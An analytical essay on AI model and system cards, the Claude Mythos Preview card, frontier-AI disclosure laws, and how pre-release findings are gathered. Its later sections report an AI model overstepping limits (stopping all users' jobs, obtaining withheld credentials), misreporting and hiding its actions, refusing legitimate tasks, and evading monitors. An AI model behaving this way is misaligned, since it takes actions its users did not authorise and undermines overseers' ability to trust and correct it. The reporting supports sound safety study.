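# Model cards and the use of reliability engineers' feedback before an AI model is released

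## Model cards, system cards and reliability engineering

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a document describing the model's purpose, test results and limitations. The original, short form of this document is the model card. Several developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models publish a longer form, the system card, which also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software that the company offered it only to selected partners. Most of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports formal tests, but one paragraph late in the document reports the experience of the company's reliability engineers, who keep its services running. They concluded that the model "still cannot be left alone in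 a production environment to use generic mitigations."

A production environment is the live system that users depend on. A generic mitigation is a standard action, such as undoing the latest software change, that limits the damage of an outage before anyone knows its cause. In other words, the engineers would not let this model handle an outage unsupervised.

That sentence is strange for a safety document because it comes with no score or count of cases. Anthropic placed it in a chapter of staff impressions and asked readers to treat that chapter as "illustrative", carrying no weight for or against the formal evaluations. Yet in an earlier chapter of the same card, Anthropic lists reports from internal users among its ways of judging catastrophic risk, while calling them "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". So it is not obvious whether the remark is advice for customers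 or evidence about how capable the model is. To decide, readers need to know something about what cards are for and what reliability engineers do.

### The first model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google, argued that developers released machine learning models with almost no information about where they failed. People discovered the failures only after being affected by them. The graduate student Joy Buolamwini, for example, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. Makers of electronic components already supplied datasheets showing how each part behaved under different conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar record for models, one to two pages long with nine headings. They filled in a card for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

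| Heading | What belongs there | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended Use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photos; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may change performance | Age and gender tested; lighting and camera type also relevant |
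| Metrics | Measures chosen, and why | Four error rates, to expose differences between groups |
| Evaluation Data | Data behind the test results | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training Data | Data the model learned from | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Many more false "smiling" labels among older men |
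| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms | Faces belong to public figures; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Concerns that fit nowhere else | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

The ninth heading, "Caveats and Recommendations", is for concerns not covered under the other headings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using it to say whether the results show a need for further testing, whether the test data missed a relevant group, and whether users need any more advice. A caveat can be a weakness of the model or a limit on what a test result shows. All of the smile detector's caveats are limits on what its test results show.

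The paper's other worked example, a card for a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is, comes closer to the reliability engineers' remark. Its Intended Use section rules out fully automated moderation and says a person should stay involved, which is roughly what Anthropic's engineers concluded about outages eight years later. The example also shows that users can notice a fault before tests measure it. Some users of the first version had found that it handled words like "gay" and "lesbian" badly. The card's test results confirm this for version 1 and show much more even performance in version 5. Mitchell and colleagues thought that writing a card at launch might have helped the developers find such faults sooner.

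"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and says that any standard format is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. It recommends also using outside audits, adversarial testing and better channels for user feedback.

### System cards and risk reports

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written at the software company Red Hat, uses the common comparison of a model to an engine, which needs a car around it to go anywhere. The rest of the car is the interface, the connected tools, the input and output filters, and the monitoring. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a description of the model alone will miss some of it.

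Companies don't follow this distinction consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their frontier models. Google favours model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Meta has 22 system cards, written for ordinary users, about the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. A system card may also report tests that focus on the model. Anthropic explains that its tests for misaligned behaviour in Mythos Preview looked largely at the underlying model and did not specialise in products such as its coding tool, Claude Code. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* calls the Mythos Preview system card a model card and gives its length as 244 pages. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts 319 pages in the card for two later Anthropic models.

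Some of that growth comes from safety evaluations and risk assessments, which now fill much of a frontier model's card. The 2018 template was made for models with a single task, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has no dedicated structure for this material. Beyond what the law requires, each developer decides where to put it and how much to publish.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which it describes as assessments of the overall danger from all its models, taken together with the safeguards around them. A system card covers one new model and how that model changes the assessment. The company publishes a system card with every major release but a risk report only at intervals. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic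 risks, requires it to publish a discussion of what has changed. This division is not strict, since Anthropic issued a separate risk report on Mythos Preview alone. That report assesses whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm later. It examines specific routes to such harm, including planting back doors in code and poisoning the training data of future models.

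A model card can mention outages simply because a customer might otherwise give the model control of a live service, whereas a document about catastrophic risk would include such a remark only if it had some link to catastrophe.

### What a reliability engineer does in an outage

Reliability engineering is the work of keeping a live service running. The discipline developed at Google, which has published much of its standard literature. Engineers largely agree on the order of steps for handling an outage.

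Incident response begins when monitoring software, which tracks signs of trouble such as error rates, pages the engineer on call. Setting up these alerts well takes substantial work. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns that engineers who receive too many pages start to skim or ignore them, and then miss a real one.

The next step is to get the system working as well as possible, while saving logs and other evidence for later. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises doing this before looking for the cause, though most people's instinct is to look for the cause first. Generic mitigations serve this purpose. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, defines them as actions an engineer can take without fully understanding the outage. Examples include rolling back to an earlier version of the software known to work, draining traffic from a broken site to a healthy one, and adding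 capacity to a service that has more requests than it can handle. Mace notes that users stop suffering once the engineer mitigates, and the investigation can then proceed calmly, whereas if the engineer investigates first, users suffer until someone has found the fault, written a fix and applied it. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an engineer who released a change that had passed thorough testing but took down a critical service. The outage lasted four minutes because the engineer rolled the change back immediately.

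Before acting, the engineer still has to know at least what kind of failure it is. Mace describes what happens if a new release is causing errors at one site and the engineer drains that site without noticing the release. Half an hour later the next site upgrades, and the same errors appear there. Mitigations also carry risks, and Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends accepting a riskier one only for a more severe outage.

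Once the service is working again, the team writes an incident retrospective, or postmortem. It records the incident, its impact, the response, the contributing causes and what should change. Google asks teams not to blame anyone in the postmortem, because engineers who fear punishment hide problems. It also has senior engineers check whether the analysis of causes went deep enough.

Failures usually have more than one cause. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a teaching example, concerns a fictional search engine for Shakespeare that goes down for 66 minutes. Traffic is exceptionally high because scholars have discovered a new sonnet. The sonnet contains a word found nowhere else in Shakespeare, and users search for it. Searches for words the engine can't find trigger a small software fault that slowly uses up the servers' resources. On a normal day nobody would notice the fault, and billions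 of searches were lost only because it coincided with the heavy traffic. A retrospective that named only one of these causes would leave the service open to a repeat.

### How this differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld, a benchmark in the Mythos Preview card, tests a model on everyday computer jobs, such as editing documents, with at most 100 actions per task. Anthropic reports that the model succeeded on 79.6% of first attempts, averaged over five runs. The model is given each task at the start, and each failure lowers the score by a fraction of a percentage point.

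During an outage, an engineer has to work out what the problem is from graphs and logs, many of which are irrelevant. In a large system, many measurements will also rise and fall together by coincidence. Users stay locked out while the engineer waits for better evidence. There may also be no broken part to find. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea of a major outage in which no single component fails, using the example of a day in 2019 when people mostly could not find places in Japan on Google Maps.

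Errors also spread. Google's *AI in SRE* contrasts damaging mistakes in production with those in development sandboxes, the isolated test systems where most benchmarks run. In a minor case at Anthropic, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job on a shared server, and the model stopped every similar job, for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

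Google Cloud sounds less wary than Anthropic's engineers, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) walks through a simulated outage and describes matching symptoms to a standard mitigation as "a perfect task for an LLM" (a large language model). It presents the model as a copilot with a human in the loop, and Anthropic's engineers objected only to leaving a model alone. They also credited it with a fast first analysis, but faulted its reasoning about causes.

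An outage therefore exposes weaknesses that a benchmark can easily miss. But it is a much worse measurement, because nobody can rerun a real outage with a different model, and the engineers' remark includes no failure rate for comparison. Google addresses this by building evaluations from past operational experience and running them on its AI agents every night, which suggests that the gap between the two kinds of test can narrow.

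### From training to release

The release of Mythos Preview shows where such experience enters the process. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at different points in training. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic first kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team checked it for dangerous behavior. On February 24, it deployed an early version internally, for use by its own staff and systems. Reports then came in from pilot use, which is early use by staff or selected partners, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to misbehavior it had seen. Specialists tested several snapshots for dangerous capabilities and wrote up their findings, and colleagues commented. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the key determinations under the RSP,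 then judged how the model changed the company's last risk report. Anthropic released the model to the partners on April 7, six weeks after internal deployment began.

The model kept changing over those six weeks, which makes any staff remark harder to interpret. Anthropic states that the evaluations in the card come from the final snapshot unless it says otherwise. Staff impressions build up more gradually, probably across several versions, and the reliability engineers' paragraph doesn't identify a snapshot. Some complaints about early versions, such as prose too full of jargon for even experts to follow, had largely faded by the end, but others remained. The clearest theme in feedback on the final model was its habit of continuing past obstacles when it should have waited for a person. Mitchell and colleagues put the version number under the first of their nine headings partly so that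 readers could match known bugs to the right version of a model. A reader has to assume that the sentence about production environments describes the version the partners received.

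## What a model card is expected to contain

No law required Anthropic to publish its reliability engineers' opinion of Mythos Preview. Developers of frontier models are now subject to a California law and to European Union rules, which have their own code of practice. Laws in New York and Illinois will also apply from January 2027. All of these focus on catastrophic harm, so they mostly do not cover a model that only handles outages badly. They do extend to a developer's own use of its models, but the information they require about that use goes mainly to government offices.

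### California's law

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as a milder version of a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model that took less computing to train is not a frontier model under this law, however capable it is.

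The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller company only has to give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its own safety framework, which it must publish as well. A developer can meet these reporting requirements by including the information in a system card or model card.

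That list has no equivalent of "Caveats and Recommendations", the ninth heading of the 2018 template. A developer could comply fully without disclosing any weakness unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Catastrophe has a narrow meaning here. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and the model would have to contribute in one of three ways:

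- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a model on call for a payment network misread an outage, undid the wrong software change and took the network down for a day, the losses might pass $1 billion. This probably wouldn't count, though, because an honest mistake by a model doing its assigned job isn't any of the three.

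Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and restricts them within government to people who need to know. An engineer's finding would reach the state only if the developer included it in a catastrophic risk assessment, and then only in summary. This could happen at Anthropic, which lists internal users' reports among its ways of judging such risk, but the law doesn't require it.

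The duty to publish a transparency report begins when third parties can use the model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release, and this would not have required a report.

A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue for a developer to count as "large".

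### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of this text almost word for word. They kept the definition of catastrophic risk, the contents of the transparency report, the clause that lets a card serve as that report, the grounds for redaction and the confidential summaries on internal use. They therefore treat engineers' findings the same way California does.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one close to California's. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York. It also sets up an office that may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could in principle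 ask for findings from internal use later without a new statute.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

The table gives the main differences. A "critical safety incident" includes an injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

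| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Who receives the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
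| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for staff who report | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | No section on this | The same staff as in California, plus any employee who reports a violation in good faith |

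The Illinois audit could give an outsider more access to engineers' findings than anything in the other two laws. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor checking how a company assesses risk from internal use might well ask to read staff reports. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. But the auditor judges whether the company obeyed the law and its own framework, so a complaint that the model handles outages badly would matter only if the framework had promised to consider such complaints.

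Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects some employees who report problems outside the model card. A frontier developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate it, or retaliate against an employee who does. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

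Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who used it every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

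Under California's SB 53, a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose duties include responding when a model escapes its limits would probably qualify, but one who keeps servers running may not. Other staff in California must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place. Illinois protects more staff because its act also covers any employee who reports a violation of it in good faith.

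These protections matter if a company lies about a serious danger, but they do little for an engineer whose manager cuts an accurate, undramatic paragraph from the card, since the omission would usually break no rule.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Its Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is optional, and a company may prove compliance by other means. The Act's duties for these companies began on August 2, 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall. Article 101 caps their fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,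 whichever is higher.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is one of two chapters in the Code that deal with documentation. It covers nearly all general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones. Developers must record a set list of facts about a model by the time it goes on the market, and may use the Code's Model Documentation Form to do so. DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models* describes the form as a standardized account of the model's key characteristics, such as its architecture. Developers keep each version of the documentation for ten years. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, can request the contents, and companies that build products on the model receive the parts meant for them. Developers must publish contact details for such requests, but the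 chapter only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation itself.

This chapter offers the most promising route for a customer who wants findings from the developer's staff, though it doesn't require such findings. A company building on the model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. A firm that planned to put a model in charge of handling outages could ask what the developer's engineers had seen, but the developer could still withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information.

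The other chapter, the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

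Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The only redactions allowed are those that national security laws require, so the regulator can see much that a public card would leave out. The report must include:

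- a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail
- an account of how the company decided to proceed
- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from independent evaluators
- a description of the versions of the model on the market or in use, and how their risks differ

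Companies update the report when events undermine its argument, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

This chapter addresses internal use more directly than any of the state laws. The report must describe "how the model has been used", including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, but this doesn't amount to a list of what went wrong. The risk analysis must include staff findings about serious incidents or near misses, and a near miss can also be a reason to update the report. An engineer's view that a model reasons poorly about the causes of outages would rarely qualify for inclusion.

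The chapter also commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence for this include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Good channels make it more likely that an engineer's finding reaches whoever writes the card, but this commitment doesn't require anyone to publish the finding. The drafting chairs thought existing legal protection for AI whistleblowers in Europe was inadequate, and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel.

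### What three companies publish

Cards differ a great deal because so much is left to the developer. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five frontier models. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card had the most detailed system-level reporting. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 put more weight on matters such as the model's environmental footprint.

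Google splits this material between two documents. For Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model from 2026, it published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed at length. The table compares these with the Mythos Preview and GPT-5 cards. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because the GPT-5 card dates from 2025.

| | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
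|---|---|---|---|
| Format | System card of 244 pages, plus a separate risk report | System card | Model card of 14 pages, plus a report of 217 |
| Catastrophic risks | Tests for dangerous capabilities, judged against the last risk report | Biological risk assessments and cybersecurity stress tests | Several capability thresholds in cyberattack, biology and evading oversight that Google could not rule out |
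| Unwanted behavior | Tests for misaligned behavior, mostly on the underlying model | Tests for deception and for flattering the user | Tests for hallucination, flattery and pressing on with infeasible tasks |
| Experience inside the company | Staff impressions, including those of reliability engineers | Not among the contents that Mamirov and colleagues list | Assessment of how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind |
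| Everyday weaknesses | Not fit to apply generic mitigations unsupervised; tends to continue when it should wait for a person | Covered through tests such as those for deception | "General limitations of frontier models such as hallucinations"; occasional slowdowns and timeouts; patchy recent knowledge |

Google's warning about hallucinations would apply to almost any language model. Its warning about slowdowns and timeouts is more specific to Argon, but it concerns how promptly Google's servers respond, and Google doesn't say how often requests fail or under what load. Google was warning that the model itself may be slow or unavailable, whereas Anthropic's engineers were judging how well a model looks after other services. Anthropic's caveat is more useful because it names a setting, a task and a precaution, though it doesn't include a failure rate either.

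Google is more exact in its long report, where it states, for example, that hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds. Mowshowitz still found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever one Argon beat. Google describes its safeguards vaguely to protect trade secrets. In the short card, it reports that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which shows only that Google had set some limit and Argon met it.

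The precision of OpenAI's caveats is harder to judge. Mamirov and colleagues recorded which subjects the GPT-5 card covers, and a card can cover many subjects with either vague or precise caveats.

### Research on gaps in cards

The same paper also covered 100 model cards from outside the frontier companies, taken from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% of these described the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned uses to avoid, often only in general terms. The cards were also hard to compare because there were 947 different section names across the whole sample, including 97 for usage information.

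Mamirov and colleagues then built an automatic scoring system, the Atlas of the title. For each item on a list, software searches the web for a model's public documentation, and three language models decide by majority vote whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Safety evaluation accounts for 25% of the total score, and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks account for another 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

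The models lost the most points on deception (148 across all models), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each item is worth 4 points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. They therefore received only about a quarter of the available points for documenting deception tests.

These scores measure whether a developer has documented something, not whether the documentation is true, and a failed web search could be mistaken for a missing disclosure. The paper's text mentions 23 items, but its table lists 36. The paper also calls the scores "compliance" and uses the AI Act's Annex IV as a baseline, whereas the EU's Transparency Chapter implements Annexes XI and XII. A score of 80% on the Atlas therefore doesn't mean 80% compliance with the rules for these models.

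A bigger problem for engineers' findings is that none of the 36 items concerns performance in live operations. The nearest is "out-of-scope use cases", worth 3 points. Anthropic could therefore have deleted its reliability engineers' paragraph without losing credit on any item specifically about such findings.

Mamirov and colleagues offer a plausible reason why such findings go missing. Engineers, safety teams and communications staff work separately, each group's knowledge stays in internal wikis and scattered reports, and nobody has the job of bringing it together.

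In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower question of whether readers can make sense of published test results. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and built a tool that gathers over 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published result lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same test, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none.

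In the study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A benchmark score in a card is therefore often less reliable than it looks. This makes the contrast with staff impressions somewhat weaker, since readers usually can't check either.

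Dhar and colleagues proposed the similarly named EvalCards after reviewing 68 papers. An EvalCard is a concise summary of a model's evaluations, meant to be easy to write, read and find. In one of their worked examples, the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has no entries under safety evaluations or outside risk assessments.

Dhar and colleagues also want cards to link each outside risk assessment to the "tested model version". Outside evaluators often work before release, so their results may describe a version that no customer will use. The proposal covers only outside assessments, but staff impressions such as those in the Mythos Preview card need a version label at least as much. The EU's Model Report comes closest to making this a rule, since it must show how evaluation scores compare across model versions. The state laws require only a release date.

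Even released models are hard to tell apart. Reuel and colleagues had to write software to match labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" before they could compare results. Snapshots that never leave the company may have no public name, so a card would have to identify them by at least a date or stage of training.

### Short cards and long ones

The people who most need a caveat are often the least likely to read a long document. An engineer deciding whether to connect a model to a live service has perhaps ten minutes, and could easily miss the warning about this in Anthropic's long model card. Short cards are also easier to compare. Mamirov and colleagues propose a common core of 20 to 30 fields, including known limitations, in a format that software can read. Developers are also more likely to produce short cards, because every extra form takes staff time. Reuel and colleagues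 note that developers have not widely adopted documentation that requires them to re-enter the same information.

A short model card can leave out what readers need to judge a complicated claim. The statement "the systemic risks are acceptable" is of no use to readers without the argument behind it, and they can't check a score without the prompts and sample outputs. A fixed list of fields also favors questions that someone thought of in advance. A template's designer probably wouldn't have included a field for how the model behaves halfway through an outage, and Anthropic could cover this only because its card is long and loosely organized.

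Publishing both kinds of document, as Google did, seems the obvious answer, and Mowshowitz greeted it with "This is The Way." Reuel and colleagues propose something similar, a single record with different views for researchers and policymakers. But this helps customers only if the developer moves its most practical warnings into the short document, and Argon's short card has some of the most generic caveats of all. A sentence like the one from Anthropic's reliability engineers, with the version they used and a pointer to their evidence, would add only a few lines to a 14-page card.

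## How engineers' findings are gathered before release

In the 42 days between the internal release of Claude Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card, findings from real use reached the card in four ways. Staff reported what they noticed, an automated system searched records of internal use, outside partners sent feedback, and Claude (Anthropic's family of models) searched the company's internal issue reports. This work could begin only after the 24-hour check that preceded the internal release.

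### The 24-hour review

Anthropic introduced this review because early training results suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and it worried that the model might damage the company's infrastructure. The reviewers came from the alignment team (which studies whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the interpretability team (which studies what happens inside a model) and the security team. Only a small testing group could use the model that day.

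The reviewers ran roughly a dozen quick checks in parallel, including:

- an enlarged version of the company's automated audit, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behavior
- tests on a version of the model altered to be less aware of being tested
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities
- measurements of how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down
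- a replay of a week of real requests to internal coding agents, with monitoring
- a look through its recent behavior in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into a single recommendation to go ahead. Research leadership reviewed it and then lifted the block.

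The reviewers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it hadn't carried out or submitting proofs it knew were wrong.

The review also missed the worst problems. Anthropic says that the most concerning behavior it eventually saw "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use", and that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. Staff later recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In some, the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and in a very few it tried to hide what it had done. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar behavior, but nobody could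 tell how far this would carry over into real work.

In a later retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the reviewers had not tested enough long sessions, in which the model works by itself for hours. The automated auditor has difficulty simulating very long sessions convincingly. Keeping the testing group small made the review safer, but the model was tested on fewer kinds of work than it would be used for a day later. The reviewers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on blatant failures. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot and more tests inside the coding tools its staff use.

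*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the review as an important detail that other readers had overlooked. I think that is fair, though the admission of what the review missed is at least as important.

### How much use it takes to see a rare failure

Even a much better review would probably have missed some of these problems, because they are so rare. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of running *n* trials without seeing it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, this has to fall to 5%. Solving for *n* gives about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

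The table applies the rule to rates that Anthropic reports from internal use, mostly of earlier versions. The company gives each rate as an upper limit, so the figures in the last column are minimums.

| Behavior | Reported rate | Use needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | 30,000 completions |
| Clearly dishonest behavior | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1.5 million completions |
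| Sharing confidential material through outside web services | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1.5 million completions |
| Clear attempts to cover up a violation | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts | 3 million transcripts |

A completion is a single output from the model. A transcript records a whole session, which usually contains many completions, so the last row requires far more use of the model than the others.

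Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were in the 24-hour review. If the reviewers examined 1,000, they had about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 10,000 sessions, and about a 0.1% chance of seeing one that occurs in one in a million.

Real failures aren't independent, though, which can help testers. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed for the task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. A few hundred sessions with broken tools might therefore reveal more than many thousands in which everything works. By June, Anthropic was using this in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, where some of the test scenarios continued real sessions in which misbehavior had occurred. This approach only works for kinds of failure that somebody has already seen.

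### Reports from staff and partners

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, and their informal feedback appears in two parts of the card. The alignment chapter covers complaints about the model's conduct, such as continuing when it should have waited for a person. The chapter of staff impressions covers how well the model did its work and includes the reliability engineers' paragraph.

Some feedback was positive. Mythos Preview can delegate parts of a job to other copies of itself, called subagents, and users saw it question a subagent's wrong conclusion that earlier models would have accepted. Users also reported problems that had mostly faded by the final version. The model had refused some legitimate research tasks, responded to requests nobody had made, and spent too much effort on progress notes when its working memory was nearly full.

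Anthropic calls some of these complaints "frequent" and others "scattered", but gives no counts. Counts wouldn't help much, because the people who send in feedback are not a random sample of users. Staff who worked with the model interactively often found it slow and got less out of it than colleagues who gave it a long job and came back later. Disappointed users probably went back to their old tools and stopped reporting, which would make later feedback look better. But few people write in when nothing goes wrong, which would make the feedback look worse.

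Users also can't report mistakes they don't notice. Several engineers said that checking the model's work had become the bottleneck because its mistakes were subtler than those of earlier models and took longer to find.

Still, staff reports can include findings that no other channel would pick up. For example, an engineer who knows a service well can tell that the model has blamed the wrong component for an outage, but a monitor that looks for broken rules would not flag that transcript.

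The card covers the outside partners' feedback in one sentence. Their small-scale pilot use turned up no serious alignment incidents and no new concerns. This is reassuring only about common failures. By the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Even if the partners had run 3,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still have been almost one in 1,000 sessions.

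### Monitoring of internal use

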